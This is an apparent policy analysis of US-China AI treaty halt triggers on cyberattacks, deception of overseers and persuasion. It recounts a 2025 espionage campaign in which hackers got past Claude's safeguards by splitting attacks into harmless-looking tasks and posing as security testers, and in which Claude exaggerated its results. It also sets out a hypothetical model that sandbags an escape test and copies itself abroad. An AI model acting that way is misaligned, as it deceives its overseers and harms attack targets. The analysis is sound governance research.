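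These figures are illustrative, and the main example assumes that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Governments that believed this would be easy to persuade to cooperate. Gan also treats monitoring as a financial cost and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, so a real agreement could fail sooner. But it could last longer if the two countries limited the supply of chips. MIRI's draft would allow its executive council to cap annual chip production.

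If monitoring failed, only a government's own fear of losing control of AI would restrain it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined both governments learning how to build a superintelligence cheaply and in secret. Each government would need to be much more afraid to refrain from building it than to sign a treaty that let each watch the other. So signing the treaty is weak evidence that a government would comply with it unobserved.

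### Hacking as a means of enforcement

MIRI disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about a treaty, but both sides would use hacking against a dangerous AI project. MIRI's draft treaty permits members to sabotage a forbidden project through cyber operations or seize its chips, with military strikes as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would threaten much the same as part of their deterrence strategy. A trigger that stopped states from building better hacking models might therefore weaken the means of enforcing the halt.

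Existing tools may be good enough to attack a rival's AI laboratory. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, long before today's AI. They also sketch a possible first stage, well before any ban on training, in which Washington and Beijing promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Under that promise, each country could keep its hacking models and still use them against a rival's AI laboratory.

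## How much both states want AI for hacking

Supporters of a shorter list say that Washington and Beijing want AI for hacking too much to accept it as a halt trigger. Events since late 2025 allow a partial check of that claim. Intelligence agencies rarely describe their own operations, so most of the evidence comes from leaks to newspapers, the companies whose models the agencies use, and accusations by one government against the other.

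### American plans and tools

In late February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. The software would look for flaws that American hackers could use to enter and degrade those systems in a war, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. The findings would be used in American war plans, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*. Planners would want this because AI could replace some of the skilled labour needed to keep many routes into these networks open. A route into a power company's network can stop working when the company updates its software.

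The report relied on unnamed sources and described talks rather than a finished system. In Beijing's protest, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States had positioned itself inside China's critical infrastructure before AI came along, Zhao reported. American officials make a similar accusation against China's Volt Typhoon hackers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, provides better evidence, because it went against its own department, the Pentagon, to get a model. In February the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and officials called the company a "supply chain risk". But by April the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking, according to Curi and Caputo.

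At first the NSA may have wanted Mythos for defence. Most of the other organisations with access were searching their own systems for holes. By May the agency was testing the model on Microsoft's software (Curry, 2026, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*). These tests could serve defence or offence, since both American offices and foreign targets run Microsoft products. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). The engineers were also building custom applications for the agency, but it was unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation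 (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*).

Curi and Caputo also reported that in April CISA, the agency that helps defend American banks and power plants, still had no access to Mythos. This is weak evidence that Washington put attack ahead of defence, because Anthropic chose who received the model and had given it to more than 40 companies and organisations to strengthen their defences.

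### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented Chinese case also involves an Anthropic model. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

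A human operator named a target. The group's software then split the attack into tasks small enough to look harmless by themselves and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted what it found by intelligence value. Humans approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

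Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though this figure doesn't measure how successful the hacking was. The hackers relied mainly on ordinary tools that anyone can download, so AI saved them staff time more than it gave them new techniques. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

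A state could probably run this campaign without crossing the Beijing cyber line, because humans authorised each escalation and nobody has reported serious financial losses from it. If drafters narrowed the line to attacks that no human had approved, the campaign would clearly be allowed. In a negotiation, an intelligence service would most want to protect this kind of spying, in which software does most of the work and an officer signs off at intervals.

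Outsiders cannot check much of the account. Anthropic did not explain how it identified the hackers or name any of the targets, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The company also has a commercial interest in persuading defenders that they need AI. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the newspaper that key parts of the operation still depended on humans, although he agreed that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI.

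Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Beijing answers most such charges this way. When the United States and its allies accused Chinese state hackers of entering critical networks around the world, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, another spokesman gave nearly the same reply (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025). After Washington accused twelve Chinese nationals of hacking in March 2025, Lin called the United States the world's largest "empire of hackers" (Wang, *China rejects US hacking accusation, calls out hypocrisy*, 2025).

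China's government says it never hacks, so it cannot easily ask for an exemption for its own hackers. It could sign a trigger on cyberattacks without admitting that it was giving anything up, which might make the item easier to agree on than supporters of a shorter list expect. But the same denial would make China's signature less meaningful. The limits that a spy agency might really keep, such as a ceiling on how capable its models may be, require both sides to discuss what they already have, and Chinese diplomats cannot do that while maintaining the official position.

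Chinese military purchasing gives some evidence that doesn't depend on American accusations. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) read thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, seeking AI for command, communications, targeting, cyber operations and other military functions. These requests show what the army wants to buy, not what it has, and the most sensitive hacking projects are unlikely to appear in a public tender.

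### What Claude Mythos could do

In April 2026 a company announced a model that came close to the Beijing cyber line and may have crossed it. Neither government had an agreement to follow, so their reactions give a rough idea of what each wanted.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), all Anthropic staff, give a technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model and a program's source code in a sealed environment and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported either nothing or a flaw with a demonstration of how to exploit it. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a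 thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

Mythos Preview improved most at writing working attacks, which is harder than finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had one by morning. It didn't always succeed. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart but could not turn it into a working attack.

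Mythos needed only a short instruction, which on most readings comes close to the autonomy that the Beijing item describes. But the tests used software in a sealed container with no defenders watching, so they don't show that the model could carry out a whole attack on a company. If the item had been a halt trigger, inspectors would have had strong grounds for a fuller test, and the outcome might have depended on what the drafters meant by "autonomously".

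Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically to hack. They say the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This means a government would give up much more by accepting a hacking trigger. It would be agreeing to stop when models became very good at programming, a skill both countries want for their economies as well as for spying.

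### Who sought access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to a limited group of companies and organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tested the model, described it as "extremely autonomous" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Ten days after the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss how the government could use the model.

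A representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, and they refused. The meeting was unofficial, but Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* reports that American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and that the National Security Council reacted with alarm. The request may have been defensive, since Chinese banks run much of the same software as American ones and could have used Mythos to repair it. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, or whether the NSA's use of the model in its first months was defensive.

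In a June commentary, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank in Beijing, treated Mythos as a reason for China to catch up. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) describes the restricted release as an "exclusive AI club" that shuts out most countries, and argues that China should respond with technology it controls itself. Li acknowledges that such models can penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defence, and calls for international cooperation on the risks, but doesn't suggest that anyone stop training them.

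### The American export order

On 9 June Anthropic released one version of a newer model, Mythos 5, to trusted partners and another, Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack, and it came out less than three months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 give restricted information about cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

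On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either version, even a foreign employee in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says one of the two legal grounds was a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the order also covered citizens of friendly countries, and that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

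People involved disagree about why the White House imposed export limits on Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the weakness in Fable's safeguards.

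Anthropic thought the reaction excessive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method exposed routine flaws, and that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found them when given the same task. If that is right, the order did not deny Chinese hackers anything they would have gained from this method, though the same would not be true of Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warns that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. A halt trigger with a badly chosen threshold would cause that problem on a larger scale, because it would also stop training.

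On 26 June the department let some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to ensure that "America remains the global leader in AI" while protecting security. Four days later the department lifted the remaining controls. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option to reimpose the controls. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

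On the public record, neither government asked anyone to stop training. Washington wanted American agencies and companies to have the model, and wanted to keep it from foreigners at least until it trusted the safeguards. Beijing wanted a copy, if American officials are right about the Singapore request. States behave this way when they want a capability for themselves and fear a rival having it.

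The episode is weaker evidence about what the two governments would do under a treaty, since a state that refuses to stop alone might still stop together with its rival. It does show that the American government can act within days when it sees a threat from a model, which is the speed a halt would need. Officials took a widely used product off the market because of a single weakness in its safeguards. They meant to cut off only non-Americans, but Americans lost access too.

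### What both governments have to fear

On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reported. An executive order of 2 June reflected some of that worry. It set up a channel for infrastructure operators to work with the government and AI companies to repair flaws before anyone exploited them. It also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, according to S&P Global. These organisations have small security teams, and most could not match an attacker with a model like Mythos.

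The methods of the 2025 campaign have since spread well beyond states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found state services, criminals and lone individuals all using AI agents to run most steps of an attack. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. A criminal affiliate of the ShinyHunters group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing almost all the work.

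These attackers all used models weaker than Fable and Mythos and, in some cases, attack software that anyone can download. So the advantage a state gets from automating its hacking may be brief. A halt on frontier training would prevent criminals from getting much better tools, but it would not take away the ones they already have.

The flaws that Mythos Preview found put both countries at risk, because people in both use the same operating systems and browsers. When Anthropic announced the model, the software's makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, according to Carlini and colleagues.

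Both supporters and opponents of a halt can cite this. A criminal with a similar model could have exploited the flaws in either country, but Anthropic was looking for them so that the makers could fix them. A halt on training a year earlier might have left the flaws for someone else to find.

Shared software also makes it harder for a spy agency to profit from what it finds. Suppose an agency discovers a flaw in a program that both countries use. Keeping it secret is worth *v* a month in intelligence. Each month there is a chance *ρ* that a rival or a criminal finds the same flaw and does damage *D* to the agency's own country. If the agency reports the flaw for repair, it gets nothing and loses nothing. It therefore does better by keeping the secret only when

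*v* > *ρD*.

With invented values of *v* = 1 for the monthly benefit of a hoarded flaw and *D* = 20 for the damage if someone else finds it, keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile as long as the monthly chance of rediscovery stays below 5%. If good models in many hands raised that chance from 2% to 10%, each hoarded flaw would bring a monthly benefit of 1 and an expected monthly loss of 2. Reporting more flaws in response would make everyone safer, but an agency could instead use each one quickly before somebody else found it. The agency may also undercount *D*, because others pay for the damage when a hospital or bank fails.

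The fear has led to some practical cooperation. Washington proposed a direct alert channel with China for serious AI incidents, and the earlier plan to keep the strongest models from non-state actors came from the same fear. Both would help if an AI-directed attack came from a criminal gang, or from an AI system that nobody had told to attack, because each government could ask the other about it before retaliating. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* notes that neither country can easily call for restraint in hacking while both test frontier models for it. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told the outlet that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. An alert channel can work despite some of that suspicion, because a government can use it without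 revealing what its own models can do.

### The pledge of 2015

The two governments have agreed to limit hacking once before. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies, and in the summer of 2015 it prepared sanctions. On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to give its own companies a commercial advantage.

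The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, which neither side wanted to forbid. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, spoke of the theft with some professional admiration and said that American spies would have done the same given the chance.

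The security company FireEye, which had followed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for its interests, reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions had fallen sharply. The pledge seemed at first to have worked, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure had contributed, and some hackers may have become harder to detect.

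In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies, partly by breaking into the firms that managed those companies' computers. Beijing rejected the charges.

Washington had given up little in the 2015 pledge, because it said it did not steal secrets for American companies anyway. China was asked to stop something it apparently found useful. The biological weapons ban was similarly uneven, and held better in the country that had lost interest in the weapon. The threat of sanctions may have led China to pause. If so, pressure can make a government limit even hacking it values for a while, but the pressure has to last.

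The pledge was also hard to enforce, because whether a theft broke it depended on what the thief meant to do with the files. The 2025 campaign would raise the same difficulty. Its targets included technology companies and chemical manufacturers, and the hackers had Claude pick out proprietary information in the attack on one technology company. That theft broke the pledge if a Chinese firm later received the information, but probably not if an intelligence analyst just read it and filed it away.

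### Valued at home and feared abroad

Both governments value AI for hacking and also fear it, though the evidence is better for the American side. Cyber fails the mutual-fear test because each state expects to gain from its own hackers, however much it worries about the other side's.

Neither government gains when criminal hackers shut down a hospital, so both have a reason to protect powerful models from theft and to warn each other of attacks. So far, fear of criminals has not given either government a reason to stop training those models.

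A government that no longer wanted AI for hacking would have to restrict its own use of it. Washington might withdraw a model from the NSA as well as from foreigners, or Beijing might offer to limit the models its own services may use if Washington did the same. A smaller sign would be intelligence agencies reporting almost every software flaw they found, because that would show they worried more about weaknesses both countries share than about losing access to the other's systems.

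A disaster caused by a state's own hacking tools might persuade it to give them up, but the WannaCry attack of 2017 did not persuade the United States. The attackers used a method stolen from the NSA, and the attack disrupted British hospitals and Chinese universities, among many others. Later that year the US government published its rules for deciding which software flaws to report, and they still allowed agencies to keep some secret.

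## Persuasion of the public and deception of overseers

A government benefits from using AI to win over foreign voters, but it gains nothing if the AI misleads the officials who run it, and it may not discover the deception until it has relied on the system for years. The deception item on the Beijing list covers only the misleading of overseers, so someone would have to add an item on persuasion of the public before diplomats could narrow that item.

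### An AI that misleads its own side

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a model to sort intercepted messages, and first tests whether the model could break out of the agency's network. The model is able to, but it recognises the test and deliberately fails. The agency then connects it to secret files it would otherwise have withheld. The deception doesn't benefit the agency, and the rival country doesn't gain either if the model later copies itself onto computers abroad. Deception of overseers therefore passes the mutual-fear test more easily than most items on the list.

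The Chinese account of the September 2026 summit affirmed that AI must stay under human control, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* A system that hides its abilities from its operators is hardly under their control. Hinton, Yao and other scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI deception, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Until then, Chinese researchers had done little work on strategic deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks that year, along with an analysis that rated Chinese and foreign models separately on persuasion and strategic deception.

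A government that meant to cheat on a treaty would like a model that deceives foreign inspectors but is honest with its own engineers. The Beijing item presumably forbids this, because "regulators" would include any inspectors the treaty sends. A state might therefore value a small part of what the item forbids. This makes the item harder to enforce, but no harder to sign, because no diplomat could ask for an exemption to deceive inspectors.

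Trimming the list could also weaken the deception item by accident, because that item covers only deception about the lines listed before it, including cyberattacks. If negotiators deleted the cyber item, a model could consistently hide its hacking ability from its own designers without crossing any line. Even an agency that wanted a hacking model would want to know if the model was doing this. The drafters could prevent this by defining deception as misleading overseers about any dangerous ability, whether or not the list names it.

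The word "consistently" is a bigger problem, because a model that always fools its testers gets clean results and inspectors would have nothing to report. They have to catch it while it still makes mistakes. A model that beats each of ten independent checks 70% of the time gets past all ten only 3% of the time. At 95% per check the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. Real checks are not independent, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the rest, so the shift from usually being caught to usually escaping could be more sudden than in this example. A usable trigger would have to fire once testers had caught a model deceiving them a few times.

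OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, contains a related precaution against sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If testers can't get a model to show what it can do, they are to assume a conservative upper limit on its abilities instead of relying on the score.

### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 adults in Britain discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A typical combination of model and method moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control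 group. The researchers estimated that the strongest combination would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. When they surveyed some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. A model instructed to provide facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. In fact-checking, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were rated accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly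 more persuasive.

Stopping frontier training would do fairly little to protect the public from persuasion, which is a reason to leave persuasion off a list of halt triggers, whatever the two governments want. Ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size, which OpenAI had refined differently after the main training, were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at each turn and used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to pick the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. A propaganda office could use the same method during a halt.

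Models have since overtaken the best human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI persuaded 48% of the people who had opposed its position, while the human groups persuaded 24% to 34%. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, they gave 21p more after talking to AI and 7p more after talking to professional fundraisers.

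The AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. It replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It still beat them by 4.1 points after they practised against it and studied its methods. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the two sides tied.

Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was too small to detect. If a foreign campaign held such conversations with 5% of a country's voters and shifted their opinions by a lasting 1.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.1 points, which would matter only in a very close vote. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas a propaganda office has to find people who will argue about politics with a stranger for free.

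### Whether lying to testers takes the same skill

A sceptic could object that a state can't have a persuasive model without also having a deceptive one. A model that can change millions of minds might use the same ability on the engineers who audit it. The Beijing item concerns what a system is able to do, so a good propaganda model might cross the line even if it never misled its makers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a model with aims of its own could sway the people auditing it.

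The experiments give some reason to think that persuading the public and deceiving overseers take different skills. The models persuaded people by making many claims quickly, and telling them to lie did not make them more persuasive. To mislead its designers, a model also has to recognise a test, hide its reasoning and keep up a false impression over thousands of runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three levels of risk for loss of control. At the second, a model can reliably evade detection by several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A chatbot does not need this ability to persuade people about taxes. Designers can also protect themselves in ways that voters cannot, by running the model again under different conditions and studying its internal workings.

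This answer is weaker when overseers depend on what the model tells them. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). An official reading an AI system's summary of its own safety tests might be no better at noticing false claims. As companies use AI to check other AI, more oversight will depend on what models report.

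Persuading the public and deceiving overseers are overlapping skills, but a treaty can still separate them. The trigger could require evidence that a model had misled its own overseers in a test, so skill at persuading the public would not be enough to trigger a halt. An intelligence service could then keep its propaganda model without giving up anything it wanted.

### What both governments have tried

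Chinese and American organisations have both sought AI that can run influence campaigns. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the documents, GoLaxy's system follows debates on social media, builds profiles of people and uses AI to write posts tailored to them. The company had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, though this doesn't prove that anyone tried to influence them. The researchers also connected GoLaxy's work to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building a network of automated accounts or working on elections.

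The same month, The Intercept published a document in which US Special Operations Command sought a contractor for AI agents that could influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". In a 2024 wish list, the command had asked for technology to create convincing fake internet users. Like the Chinese army's tenders, these requests show what the command wanted to buy but don't establish whether it has used such technology.

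Companies that remove false accounts provide better evidence of use. In 2022 Meta took down a network on Facebook and Instagram and linked it to people associated with the US military. The next year it removed thousands of accounts from a Chinese network with links to law enforcement. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten operations that had misused its models for propaganda, scams and hacking, and judged that four probably came from China. One group used ChatGPT to write social media posts, replies to those posts, and a draft review of the group's own performance.

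OpenAI found that few real people had responded to most of this propaganda. The experiments help explain why, since the persuasion in them took place in long conversations that participants had agreed to have. But OpenAI can see only how people use its own models. It cannot see what a government does with an open model on the government's own computers, so the public record probably misses the more careful operations on both sides.

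Persuasion, like hacking, fails the mutual-fear test because each government seems to want to use it abroad. But the evidence that it benefits the government using it is weaker than for hacking. A spy agency can count the files it has stolen, while nobody has shown that AI propaganda changed an election or a policy. A government that accepts a limit on persuasion may therefore give up less than it thinks.

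### Why Beijing may fear persuasion more

China's leaders worry about their hold on power in a way that American presidents do not, since presidents hear hostile arguments every day and leave office on a fixed date. Lonergan notes that China considers how AI could affect the security of the regime and the party as well as international security. A foreign chatbot that persuaded millions of Chinese citizens to doubt the party's right to rule would be a disaster for Beijing.

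In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian governments proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations under which states would curb information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. The United States objected that such rules would justify censorship. A trigger on persuasion could revive the dispute, because China might want to count criticism of the Communist Party as manipulation, and no American government could agree to that.

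Beijing could fear persuasion and still be unwilling to give it up. The government already blocks the main American chatbots and makes Chinese companies test their own models for politically unwelcome answers, so foreigners have more trouble reaching the Chinese public than the American one. The party also relies on persuasion at home, which it calls guiding public opinion, and a rule that bound every state equally would threaten that practice. Beijing would probably welcome protection for its citizens from foreign persuasion but reject any limit on what it tells them itself.

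The two governments might find it easier to agree about faked material in a crisis, because either country could suffer from it, whoever made it. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, observes that disinformation has barely entered US-China talks on AI and usually comes up as an accusation. Anyone can make a realistic video in minutes, but experts need days or weeks to establish whether it is genuine. By then the public may be furious and diplomats may have protested.

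Dong proposes that the two sides take a few hours to consult before they respond to such material, much as the Moscow-Washington hotline gave leaders time during the Cold War. They would also ensure that both countries can read the labels that record where an image came from. These measures do not limit what a model can do, so governments could adopt them even if no treaty mentioned persuasion.

### How two companies treated persuasion

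In its original framework of December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, along with hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the ability of models to act autonomously. OpenAI defined the highest level of persuasion as the ability to produce content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The revised framework covers only abilities that could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit. The company noted that it already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigated influence operations, and argued that many of the remaining problems needed society-wide solutions.

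OpenAI kept hacking on its list of risks. If a model reaches the highest level of hacking ability, the company has committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment is close to a halt trigger for a single company. OpenAI put two forms of deceiving overseers, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, on a separate list for further research.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list is a precedent for trimming, but it does little to support the case for dropping hacking because governments prize it. OpenAI removed persuasion because it expected a different kind of harm from it, and kept hacking on the list even though governments prize hacking at least as much. The company also had a commercial interest in the decision, since persuasive chatbots are often popular, though it did not give this as a reason.

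Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the argument about persuasion unconvincing, because a problem that needs a response from society can still need one from the company. That seems right as a criticism of a company's safety rules. It has less force against leaving persuasion off a list of halt triggers, since governments have milder ways to respond, such as labelling rules and election law.

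Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. The term covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company dealt separately with models that might stop their operators from directing them or shutting them down. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

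*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people on subjects including investments and dietary supplements. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a single test score would make a poor trigger. King distinguishes manipulation, which exploits people's emotional and mental weaknesses, from rational persuasion with facts. Limiting a persuasion trigger to manipulation might be hard, because the most effective technique in the British experiments was to pile up factual claims, some of them false, and it is unclear whether that counts as manipulation or rational persuasion.

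Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still included manipulation after its April 2026 revision, but only as an exploratory item. The company recommends moderate protection against theft for a model with this capability, because the harm would come fairly slowly and society could defend itself. It would need to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to outsiders, but could keep developing it. The same goes for its hacking item. Google DeepMind therefore added persuasion to its list without treating it as a reason to stop training.

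OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess risks including harmful manipulation. The new framework lists election interference and influence operations under that heading but sets no risk levels for them, and OpenAI suggests that monitoring how people use a model may work better than testing it before release. OpenAI classifies deception by the model itself under loss of control. Its main framework was also due for another revision, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

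### A ban on superhuman persuasion

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wanted more than either company offered. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to ban AI models capable of superhuman persuasion and manipulation (Van Beek, 2025, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*). The Federal Trade Commission would first investigate such models, and Congress would authorise it to penalise their developers. Van Beek cited a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The proposal concerned American law and gave China no role. The White House did not include the ban in the action plan it published that July.

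Van Beek did not define superhuman persuasion. If it means beating the best human debaters in a written conversation, AI had reached that level by 2026, and a halt trigger set there would fire on the day the treaty took effect. OpenAI's old standard, convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests, is far higher. In the 2026 experiments, AI failed to win over about half of the people who began as opponents, even though they had much less at stake than people asked to act against their own interests.

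A trigger at the higher level might pass the mutual-fear test even though ordinary persuasion fails it. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could talk its own engineers into releasing it, or a minister into trusting it, so a government would have trouble using it safely against foreigners. Both governments could accept that trigger and keep using their current propaganda tools. The trigger would give no protection against those tools. Researchers would also have to work out how to test for such a model without exposing the testers to it.

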